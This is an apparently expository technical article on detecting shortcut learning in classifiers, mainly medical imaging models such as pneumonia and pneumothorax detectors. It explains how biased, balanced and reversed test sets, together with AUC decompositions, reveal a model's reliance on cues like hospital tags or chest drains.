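# Detecting shortcut learning in classifiers with biased test sets and explanation methods

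## What shortcut learning is and why a good test score can hide it

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model reaches the right answers through a cue that isn't part of its task. This cue, called the shortcut, predicts the answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. The model can still score very well in testing because the usual test data contain the same cue. Researchers have found shortcuts in models for images, text, speech and audio. They have studied them most closely in medical imaging, where a model that relies on a shortcut can be accurate at one hospital but miss diagnoses at another.

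### A pneumonia detector and a metal tag

In the best-known case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*). The network is a classifier, a program that scores how likely an input (here an X-ray) is to belong to a class (here "pneumonia"). The correct class of an image is its label, which in this study came from radiologists' written reports. A feature is any property of the input that the classifier can use, such as a cloudy area in the lung or a letter in the corner of the picture. The researchers trained the network on one group of images, the training set, and then scored it on a test set of images from other patients.

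The X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images carried the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A classifier that can tell the two hospitals apart can therefore guess the label fairly well. One clue to the hospital is the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray field to mark left and right, which differs from site to site. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the test images from these two sites.

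They measured the pneumonia network by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On test images pooled from both hospitals the network reached 0.931. On Mount Sinai's images alone it reached 0.805, on NIH's alone 0.733, and on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, 0.815. A trivial rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled set. The network plainly had some task skill, meaning the ability to separate the classes when the shortcut gives no help, but a good deal less of it than 0.931 suggests. (The Indiana figure is shaky, since that set held only 39 pneumonia cases.)

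Zech and colleagues' evidence includes an attribution map, an explanation that gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to the prediction, usually drawn as a heatmap over the image. Most such maps are post-hoc explanations, which means that researchers compute them after the model has been trained. The map that highlights the token came from the network trained to name the hospital, so it shows that the hospital can be identified from the image. The evidence for shortcut reliance, meaning that the pneumonia network's output changes because of the hospital, is the pattern of scores. This is less direct than the version later authors often tell, in which the pneumonia model was found to be looking at the token. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) repeats that version. The token was also not essential, because Zech and colleagues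 found signs of the hospital in most regions of the image.

### Why a held-out test set inherits the shortcut

Researchers hold back test data to catch overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training examples and fails on new ones. A random split catches overfitting well but doesn't reveal shortcuts, because the cue the model relies on is correlated with the label in the same way in both the training and test sets.

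Skin-cancer images are a starker example than X-rays. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) uses a public collection in which 8,973 of the 19,298 images of benign lesions show a coloured patch, a chart for calibrating colour. None of the 2,506 images of malignant lesions shows one. Nauta and colleagues split the images at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and the rule "if there is a patch, it is benign" has no exceptions in either set. A model that has learned this rule can correctly classify the test images that show a patch without using any information about the skin.

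A classifier can also learn shortcuts from data collected at a single hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the difference between the scanners only after going through the images by hand.

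Experiments in which researchers control the cue show most clearly how little can be learned from a score on test data from the same source as the training data. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) used pictures of handwritten digits and gave each digit its own background colour in nearly all training images. It then tested an ordinary network twice, once with the colours matched to the digits as in training and once with the colours assigned at random.

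| Training images with the matching colour | Accuracy, colours as in training | Accuracy, colours at random |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 100% | 10.4% |
| 99.7% | 100% | 33.4% |
| 99.5% | 100% | 72.1% |
| 99.0% | 100% | 89.1% |

With ten digits, guessing gives 10% accuracy. The network in the top row had learned next to nothing about the shapes of digits and the one in the bottom row had learned a great deal, yet both get perfect scores on the usual test. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) points out that a network free of the bias may well score worse than a biased one on the same test set, because the cue was raising the biased network's score.

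Machine-learning researchers call this failure the "Clever Hans" effect, and a model that shows it a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary movements of the person asking. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not. In *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) include among its causes testing on data from the same source as the training data.

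Most later work starts from the definition that Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks" but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. They call the cue behind such a rule a shortcut feature. Of all the rules a model could follow, only some fit the training data, and only some of those also work on new data from the same source. This smaller group contains both the shortcuts and the intended solution, and only data that differ systematically from the training set can separate the two.

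In their toy example, a network sorts pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could solve the task by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. It learned position, and when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing.

### Five kinds of test set

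Most methods for detecting shortcuts change how the cue correlates with the label in the test data and measure the effect on the score. The table lists the possible arrangements and the score to expect in the extreme case, a model that has learned only the shortcut. A model that can do the task without relying on the shortcut would score about the same on every arrangement if the cases were equally hard.

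| Test set | How the shortcut goes with the label | Score of a shortcut-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | As found in held-out data from the training source | High if the source contains the shortcut |
| Biased | As in training, whether found that way or built so | High |
| Balanced | Equally common in both classes | Chance |
| Reversed | With the opposite label | Below chance |
| Clean | Absent from every image | Chance |

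Standard test sets are often biased without anyone realising, as with the skin images. A conflicting case is an example in which the shortcut points to the wrong label, such as a malignant lesion with a coloured patch beside it. In a reversed test set, every example that contains the shortcut is a conflicting case, so a classifier that relies on the shortcut can score below chance. Shim, Hautamaki and colleagues planted cues in the training and test data of detectors for faked speech, and described the two extremes of performance as "near-perfect" and "worse than coin flip".

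Real models usually learn a mixture of shortcut and task, so a good score on a clean test set is evidence that a model has learned the task but poor evidence that it doesn't rely on the shortcut. A model that has learned both the patch and the lesion can do well on images without patches and still misclassify a malignant lesion that has one. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) reports that models trained on heavily biased sets stayed accurate when the test images lacked the shortcut or contained a different one, although models relied on the shortcut even at low levels of training bias.

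A "biased" test set can mean opposite things in different papers, so readers should check which meaning applies. Bahng and colleagues use "biased" for a set that repeats the training bias and "unbiased" for one in which cue and label are independent. Researchers working on skin lesions build "trap sets", in which artefacts such as patches go with one label in training and the opposite label in testing, and *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) calls the most extreme version "highly biased". A high score on a set that repeats the training bias may come from the shortcut, whereas relying on the shortcut lowers the score on a trap set.

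The names for single cases vary less. *Learning from Failure* (2020) divides examples into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting ones, and *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) calls the conflicting cases "bias-contrasting". The "unbiased" set in *Learning from Failure* is a balanced set, with equal numbers of every combination of label and cue. Balanced sets are still used regularly. In Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes, the background matches the type of bird with probability 0.95 in training and 0.5 in testing, according to *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026).

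### When is a cue spurious?

All of this assumes that someone has already decided which cues belong to the task. A metal token or a colour chart clearly does not. Other cases are harder to decide, and calling a shortcut "spurious", as most papers do, does not settle them.

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other and it arises by chance or because a third thing drives both. Bell and Wang use the tides to show why this definition is a poor guide to what a model should use. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Lighting up the night sky would not change the tides, so the correlation between the two is spurious by this definition, but it is stable, and a model could use it to predict tides fairly well.

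Few machine-learning researchers apply the causal test; only 4% of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang examined did. The most common reason for objecting to a correlation was that it fails to generalise to new data (44%), followed by its being irrelevant to the task (36%), harmful (28%) or unlike human judgement (18%). A paper could give more than one reason. Each of these criteria requires a further decision. No rule generalises to every possible dataset, so someone has to decide which data matter. Similarity to human judgement is an odd requirement for a system meant to outperform doctors.

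The grounds for calling a feature a shortcut can also conflict. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows on the X-ray. Zech and colleagues point out that a model could learn to find the tube instead of the collapse, and that models exploiting common medical practice in this way may generalise well from hospital to hospital but still be of little clinical use. In an emergency department, the patient who most needs the diagnosis has no tube yet. The tube is therefore a shortcut when the task is to find untreated patients, even if it works well as a feature at new hospitals.

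Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, define spurious correlations relative to a task. A correlation between a feature and the label is spurious, however strong it is, if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Some of these correlations exist in the world, as when waterbirds spend more time near water. Others come from the way people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. In the same pictures, the water is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but relevant if the task is to classify them by habitat, in which case the bird's body becomes spurious. This seems the most workable of the definitions, though it leaves open how to decide which features are relevant.

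Brown, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, note that shortcut learning is hard to diagnose because attributes such as age may be causally linked with disease. Older people do get some diseases more often, so a model that uses age may be using sound medical knowledge. The same model may also have learned an age gap that comes more from how a hospital gathered its images than from the disease. Brown and colleagues created such a gap by resampling chest X-rays until the patients with and without a condition differed by about a decade in age. If a model's score falls when the ages are matched, the fall shows that the model was using age, but not how much of that use was legitimate.

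A shortcut can also be a real biological association. Models that predict from tissue images whether a tumour has a mutation in the gene BRAF may instead detect microsatellite instability, a different genetic abnormality that often occurs with it. According to ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology*, accuracy fell substantially when researchers tested such models within narrower groups of patients, such as only those whose tumours had the instability.

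*Spawrious* (2023) avoids some of the argument with a narrower criterion. Since people use context too, it counts a spurious feature as harmful only when that feature alone can trigger a class with no object of that class in the picture. This works for cows and grass but helps little with age, because every patient in an X-ray has an age. For medical models, people who know the disease have to decide which features are harmful. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) gives a practical reason to involve them early, which is that behaviour that looks anomalous in a model may be valid clinical reasoning that the model rarely needs.

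## What AUC measures and how a biased test set changes it

Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network had a higher AUC on X-rays pooled from two hospitals than on either hospital's images alone. The scores differ because the pooled AUC also includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals. Grouping the comparisons by which patients have the shortcut lets us separate a classifier's skill at its task from its reliance on the shortcut.

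### Sorting the pairs

AUC is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the share of positives a classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags as the decision threshold changes. If every positive case (say, a patient with pneumonia) is paired with every negative one, AUC is the share of pairs in which the classifier gives the positive case the higher score, counting each tie as half.

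*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) gives an example with six cases in two clusters, which we can think of as images with and without a hospital's tag. The tagged images are two positives with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and a negative with 0.4. The untagged images are a positive with 0.6 and two negatives with 0.7 and 0.3. The classifier ranks eight of the nine positive-negative pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.889. Its one mistake is to rank the untagged negative at 0.7 above the untagged positive at 0.6. The untagged images form only two positive-negative pairs, so the AUC on those images is 0.5, no better than guessing.

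The general formula needs two numbers for the test set and four for the model. Let p be the share of positives that carry the cue and q the share of negatives that do. Let A11 be the probability that the model ranks a pair correctly when both cases carry the cue, A00 when neither does, A10 when only the positive does, and A01 when only the negative does. A random positive and a random negative both carry the cue with probability pq, only the positive carries it with probability p(1−q), and so on. Averaging over the four kinds of pair gives:

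AUC = pq·A11 + (1−p)(1−q)·A00 + p(1−q)·A10 + (1−p)q·A01

In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019), Kallus and Zhou proved this for any number of groups. Sudjianto and Liu published a proof six years later and presented it as the first. The formula doesn't contain disease prevalence, because p and q are shares within each class. This is why *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026), which compares test sets with different cancer rates, uses AUC as its main measure and avoids precision.

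Now take a model that uses only the cue, giving one score to every image that has it and a lower score to every image that doesn't. Pairs with the same cue status are ties, so A11 and A00 are both 1/2. A10 is 1 and A01 is 0. Putting these into the formula gives:

AUC = pq/2 + (1−p)(1−q)/2 + p(1−q) = 1/2 + (p−q)/2

Zech and colleagues' trivial rule, which ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, is a model of this kind. Its AUC of 0.861 means that Mount Sinai's share of the positives was 72 percentage points higher than its share of the negatives.

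The formula also gives the AUC that a shortcut alone would produce on a real dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A chest tube appears in 1,253 of the 3,196 images with a collapsed lung and in 170 of the 16,041 without one. So p is 0.39 and q is 0.01, and a program that detected only chest tubes would have an AUC of 0.69, which is a useful baseline for reading chest-tube studies.

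### Three models on three test sets

Suppose researchers draw three test sets from the same pool of images: a biased one with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, a balanced one with both at 0.5, and a reversed one with p = 0.2 and q = 0.8. Apart from sampling error, only the mix of pairs changes between the sets, and the model's four A values stay the same.

| Which case in the pair has the cue | Share of pairs | Biased | Balanced | Reversed |
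|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | pq | 16% | 25% | 16% |
| Neither | (1−p)(1−q) | 16% | 25% | 16% |
| Only the positive | p(1−q) | 64% | 25% | 4% |
| Only the negative | (1−p)q | 4% | 25% | 64% |

The cue-only model can be compared with two others, a skilled model and a mixed model. The skilled model does not use the cue and ranks 80% of pairs correctly whatever their cue status. The mixed model has the same skill but adds 1.19 to the score of any image with the cue. Before that addition, its scores in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1.19 higher for positives than for negatives.

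For normal scores, Kallus and Zhou give the chance of a correct ranking as Φ(difference in means / √(sum of variances)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When both cases have the cue or neither does, the mixed model has a Φ(1.19/√2) = 0.80 chance of ranking them correctly. When only the positive case has the cue, the bonus adds to the difference and the chance is Φ(2.38/√2) = 0.95. When only the negative case has the cue, the bonus cancels the difference and the chance is Φ(0) = 0.50.

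| Model | A11 and A00 | A10 | A01 | AUC, biased | AUC, balanced | AUC, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Skilled | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mixed | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

On the biased set, the cue-only and skilled models tie, and the mixed model scores higher than both. AUC rises for the same reason when researchers plant a tag in one class of the test images. A weaker bias can hide the mixed model's reliance on the cue. With p = 0.58 and q = 0.42, the mixed and skilled models both score 0.80, so we can learn very little about a model's reliance on the cue from a single AUC on a single test set.

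Two test sets reveal more. Swapping p and q leaves the first two terms of the formula unchanged, so the drop from a biased set to its mirror image is:

AUC(biased) − AUC(reversed) = (p−q)·(A10 − A01)

The gap in AUC between the test sets is 0 for the skilled model, 0.27 for the mixed model and 0.60 for the cue-only model. This gap measures how much a model relies on the cue, while the AUC within each cue group measures its skill. The mixed model has an AUC of 0.80 both among images with the cue and among images without it, so equal subgroup AUCs do not rule out a shortcut.

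Within-group AUC controls only for the cue that defines the groups, and a model may well be using a second shortcut within each group. The gap measures how much the cue disturbs the ranking, so greater skill can shrink it even if the cue adds just as much to the model's scores. If the mixed model's class separation were 3 instead of 1.19, the same bonus for the cue would produce a gap of only 0.06.

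Even on the balanced set, the mixed model scores 0.76, below its skill of 0.80, because half the pairs compare an image that has the bonus with one that lacks it. Statisticians studied this effect in diagnostic tests before it became a machine-learning problem. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) shows that, under mild conditions, the pooled ROC curve lies below the covariate-adjusted curve when a covariate, such as the patient's age, shifts the test result but is not associated with the disease. When the covariate is associated with the disease, the pooled curve can include accuracy that comes from the covariate. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) therefore recommends calculating performance within each hospital and then averaging. For the pneumonia network, that would have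 meant reporting an AUC between 0.733 and 0.805 instead of 0.931.

### Metrics built on cross-group pairs

Fairness researchers have turned the A values into named metrics. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) studied Perspective API, which scores online comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect. Words for groups that people often attack online had become a cue for toxicity. In the paper's collection of 1.8 million comments, raters judged 8% toxic overall, but 28% of those mentioning homosexuality.

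For each group they calculate three AUCs. Subgroup AUC (A11) compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. The other two compare comments that mention the group with all other comments, called the background. BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") is A01, and BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") is A10. The table shows results on short artificial sentences that are plainly toxic or harmless whichever group they name.

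| Word in the sentence | Subgroup AUC (A11) | BNSP AUC (A10) | BPSN AUC (A01) | BPSN AUC, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| straight | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Among sentences containing "homosexual", the classifier separated toxic from harmless almost perfectly, but harmless sentences with the word scored higher than toxic sentences without it more than half the time. This real product showed the same pattern as the mixed model, and subgroup AUCs alone would not have revealed it. The later version had extra training data that evened out how often such words appeared in toxic comments, and its BPSN AUC rose sharply. Results on real comments were worse and less clear-cut. The older version's scores for toxic and harmless short comments about homosexuality overlapped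 almost entirely, so it could also barely tell them apart.

Kallus and Zhou call the cross-group values xAUC and their difference, A10 − A01, ΔxAUC. The gap between mirror-image test sets is therefore (p − q) times a metric that fairness researchers already use. One of Kallus and Zhou's examples is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. After ProPublica alleged racial bias, the tool's maker defended it partly by arguing that its AUC was similar for Black and white defendants. Kallus and Zhou trained their own risk score on the COMPAS data, with higher scores for people expected not to reoffend. Its AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, but it ranked a Black non-reoffender above a white reoffender only 60.4% of the time, and a white non-reoffender above a Black reoffender 81.3% of the time.

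In the Framingham heart data, the within-group AUC was 0.768 both for women and for everyone else, and the cross-group AUCs were 0.737 and 0.795. The case for calling this difference a shortcut is weaker here, because sex is a real risk factor for heart disease.

Borkan and colleagues also propose the average equality gap, which can reveal a cue's effect even when the model separates the classes well. It compares cases of the same class. For positives, it is the probability that a case with the cue outranks one without it, minus one half, and the gap for negatives is defined the same way. A model that ignores the cue gets 0 if the cases are otherwise alike, and the maximum is 0.5. The mixed model gets 0.30 and would still get 0.30 if its class separation were 3. In one of their simulations, a score shift too small to disturb the ranking of positives above negatives left all three AUCs at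 0.99 or higher, but the average equality gap was 0.42. The gap is therefore the better early warning, though a hospital that only needs positives ranked above negatives may care more about the AUCs.

Another check is to swap the roles of label and cue, measuring how well the classifier's scores predict the cue. On the New Zealand data, using the true diagnosis alone to predict which X-rays show a chest tube gives an AUC of 0.886. He and colleagues show that a score carrying no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis cannot exceed this value. An AUC below it would not show whether the classifier uses a shortcut. The scores of a simple classifier that they had trained to detect collapsed lungs predicted the tube with an AUC of 0.909, which they consider consistent with a shortcut. This result is suggestive rather than conclusive, because patients with tubes may also have had larger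 collapses.

### How much reliance is too much?

All these metrics treat zero reliance as the ideal. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) instead use the reliance of an optimal classifier as the baseline. They reason that when a shortcut carries real information about the label in the data, the statistically best decision rule uses it to some extent, so only reliance beyond that needs explaining.

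They generated data from two hidden features, a core one that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable but easier for a network to extract, for example because it had a larger amplitude. After training, they tested each model on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. Reliance is the model's agreement with a rule based on the shortcut alone, minus its agreement with a rule based on the core feature alone, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then define:

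shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

Networks relied more on the easier feature when both features were equally predictive, and sometimes when it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced it. Networks showed the same bias on bird photographs in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became a better predictor in training, their accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell on pictures where they conflicted, and it changed far more than the optimal classifier's did.

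This baseline is more useful for explaining why networks learn shortcuts than for judging whether a given model is safe to use. If the mixed model's training data had p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, with the cue and the rest of the evidence independent within each class, the best possible ranking would give the cue a bonus of about 2.33 (ln 16 / 1.19), nearly twice the mixed model's 1.19. By the standard of the optimal classifier, then, the mixed model relies on the shortcut too little. But the optimal ranking is optimal only while the bias lasts. It scores 0.90 on the biased set and 0.43 on the reversed one, which is worse than guessing.

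*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if it adds information about the target beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none once the model is in use. Under this definition, a model should not rely on a spurious feature at all, however useful it was in training. This standard seems right for a hospital tag or a colour patch. It is harder to apply to age or sex, which may stay informative but to a different degree at each hospital.

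*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) notes that the field has no unified formal definition, and uses conflicting cases to define reliance without an optimal classifier. The definition compares two features, such as the colour of a handwritten digit and whether the digit is below five. The first result comes from pairs of images that differ in colour but not in class, and is how often the model gives both images the same answer minus how often their labels agree. The second is the same calculation for pairs that differ in class but not in colour. The shortcut bias is the second result minus the first, divided by two. For a model that uses only colour, the results are −1 and 1, so the bias is 1. For a perfect model, both results are 0, so the bias is 0.

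Li and colleagues also prove that any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut relative to the core feature. Their definition is therefore so broad that ordinary mistakes on blurry images would count. It works well for measuring how much a model relies on a cue that someone has already named, but less well for deciding whether the model has learned a shortcut at all.

A simpler version is common in medical imaging. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* reports AUC alongside the difference in true positive rate (the share of sick patients the model catches) between cases where the shortcut agrees with the label and cases where it conflicts. If the mixed model flags every image that scores above the average for positives without the cue, it catches 88% of positives with the cue and 50% of those without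 it. These rates show what share of sick patients the model misses in each group, which AUC does not, but they change with the threshold.

These definitions all concern a model's output. A model may encode a cue without relying on it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found that a sensitive attribute could be recovered about equally well from the internal features of models trained on biased and on balanced data, but the models trained on balanced data did much better on their worst-performing group.

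### Few conflicting cases, and harder ones

The pairs that reveal a shortcut are usually the rarest. In the New Zealand X-rays, only 0.6% of all pairs consist of a collapsed lung without a tube and a healthy lung with one. Ranking every one of these pairs wrong would lower a classifier's AUC by only 0.006. To measure A01, researchers have to look at these pairs separately, which leaves them with very few images.

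The DeLong method is the usual way to calculate the uncertainty of an AUC. It uses the share of negatives that each positive outranks and the share of positives that outrank each negative. The variance of the AUC is roughly the variance of the first set of shares divided by the number of positives, plus the variance of the second set divided by the number of negatives. The smaller class therefore contributes most of the variance. *powerROC* (2025), a tool for planning sample sizes, defines a 95% interval as 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. He and colleagues split their data into five test sets, each with 389 images of a collapsed lung without a tube but only 34 of a tube without a collapsed lung. If A01 were 0.5, each test set would give a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.6, and adding thousands more ordinary X-rays would hardly narrow it.

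The DeLong test compares two AUCs by dividing their difference by the estimated standard error of that difference and checking the result against a normal distribution, as *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains. The standard error depends on whether the AUCs share data. According to *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), the test for correlated curves applies when both curves come from the same cases, and the test for uncorrelated curves applies when they come from different cases. Comparing two models on one reversed test set therefore requires the correlated test, while comparing one model's AUCs on test sets from two hospitals requires the uncorrelated test.

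Biased and reversed test sets built from one pool of images often partly overlap, so neither the paired nor the unpaired version of DeLong's test fits well. Bootstrapping can handle this overlap if researchers resample the pool and rebuild both sets each time. They should resample patients rather than images if some patients have several images. The package *pROC* draws new samples from the original data with replacement, 2,000 times by default, calculates both AUCs each time and uses the standard deviation of their differences as the standard error. The mammography study *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* checks its bootstrap intervals against DeLong's and also corrects for the number of comparisons, which matters when someone tests a dozen possible shortcuts and reports the one with the largest gap.

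These intervals cover only the random variation from sampling the test set. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* points out that the DeLong method assumes a fixed, already trained model. A narrow interval is therefore good evidence about one trained network, but it does not guarantee that repeating the same training procedure would produce the same reliance.

A significant drop may have nothing to do with the shortcut, because the cases in the second test set may simply be harder. The four A values help distinguish these explanations. If the reversed set is harder overall, A11 and A00 also fall, whereas reliance on the shortcut alone leaves them unchanged and widens the gap between A10 and A01. But the A values don't help if the conflicting cases are unusual. For example, a patient with a chest tube and no visible lung collapse has probably just been treated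 for one, and the lung may still look abnormal. A model that had learned nothing about tubes could still give that X-ray a high score.

According to Tanaka and colleagues, a drop is conclusive only if the change to the test data leaves the correct answer unchanged. They study models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem. Some algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values without reordering them cannot affect how those algorithms perform. When Tanaka and colleagues stretched the values this way, a model's R² (the share of variation it explains) fell from 0.85 to 0.23, which could only have happened because the model relied on information the algorithms ignore. For algorithms that use the values themselves, stretching also changes which one wins, so the model may fail just because the correct answer has changed.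 Reversed test sets of real X-rays are closer to this second situation, since the conflicting cases are different patients with different lungs.

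## Comparing scores across subgroups, hospitals and datasets

The most direct way to look for a shortcut is to change only which cases are scored, keeping the model and its inputs the same. Researchers can score one subgroup at a time, pick negatives that resemble the positives, or test on a hospital or dataset the model has never seen. A lower score may mean that the model relied on a cue the new cases lack, or that the new cases are harder.

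### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors let the air out through a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray usually means the patient has already been diagnosed. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, while a treated one is usually benign.

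A radiologist found the drain shortcut by reviewing the errors of a standard neural network trained on NIH's public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs the network missed had no drain, so the radiologist labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as drained or not. The AUC was 0.94 for those with drains and 0.77 for those without. About 80% had a drain, so the overall AUC of 0.87 mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated.

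Those numbers are not quite consistent. If the two AUCs use the same negatives, the overall AUC must be their average weighted by group size. With drains in 80% of cases, that average is 0.91, and an overall AUC of 0.87 would require drains in about 59%. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) notes that a later count of drains in the same collection differs significantly from this one. The share of drained cases is therefore doubtful, but other teams have found the same kind of gap.

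*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) compared a new system with three earlier models on 1,962 X-rays that radiologists had checked. The earlier models' AUCs were 5.3% to 8.8% lower for collapsed lungs without chest tubes. The new system, which combines three networks and first crops the image to the lungs, had an AUC only 1% lower. But only 39 of the 195 collapsed lungs had no tube, and an AUC based on 39 positives is uncertain by roughly 0.05 to 0.08 either way, so a modest gap could easily have gone undetected.

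Graf and colleagues also used the system to look for collapsed lungs that radiologists had missed, where detection matters most. Among 20,000 X-ray studies, it flagged 62 in which it detected a collapsed lung and no tube but the radiologist had not reported a collapse. A second radiologist confirmed nine of them as missed diagnoses.

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CheXpert, which comes from Stanford Hospital, and tested them on both CheXpert and NIH images. Each test set had 300 negatives without drains and 300 positives, of which all, half or none had drains. Enlarging the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images raised every score but closed little of the gap between test sets, which fell from 10.4 to 8.0 points on CheXpert and from 17.1 to 15.6 on NIH.

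| Model and test images | AUC, all positives | AUC, with drains | AUC, without drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, NIH | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| A 2017 model, tested by Graf and colleagues | 0.895 | 0.914 | 0.816 |
| Graf and colleagues, own system | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.948 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, CheXpert | 0.810 | 0.847 | 0.767 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, NIH | 0.744 | 0.811 | 0.655 |

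The last two rows come from the same networks, which were not trained on any NIH images. The gap is nearly twice as wide at NIH. Drains look much the same everywhere, so this shortcut still works at a new hospital. The networks scored as well on NIH's drained cases as on the mixed set from Stanford, so an external test with mostly drained patients would have shown no loss in performance.

Differences in severity could explain some of this gap. Doctors tend to drain large collapses and may leave small ones to heal, so the undrained cases may be harder to see. In the tests by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, none of the negatives has a drain, so the two AUCs are A10 and A00 in the notation of the AUC decomposition. Pairs in which only the negative has a drain would settle the question, but these tests contain none.

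Kina and Petersen (2026) measured those pairs in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They trained networks on CheXpert images in which 75% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, compared with 25% of the other images. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.995 when only the positives had drains and 0.226 when only the negatives did. In the second case, it ranked an image with a drain but no collapsed lung above an image with a collapsed lung but no drain more than 75% of the time, which is hard to explain by severity alone. The test set held only 100 images, but the results of ten training runs agreed closely.

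Large pretrained models are also vulnerable. Classifiers built on two of them, MedImageInsight and MedSigLIP, both scored about 0.90 on the favourable pairs, but 0.64 and 0.57 respectively on the unfavourable ones. When Kina and Petersen rescaled the ordinary network's scores separately for images with and without drains, its AUC was 0.73 on both kinds of pair. The network had learned something about collapsed lungs, but the drain's effect on its scores had hidden this.

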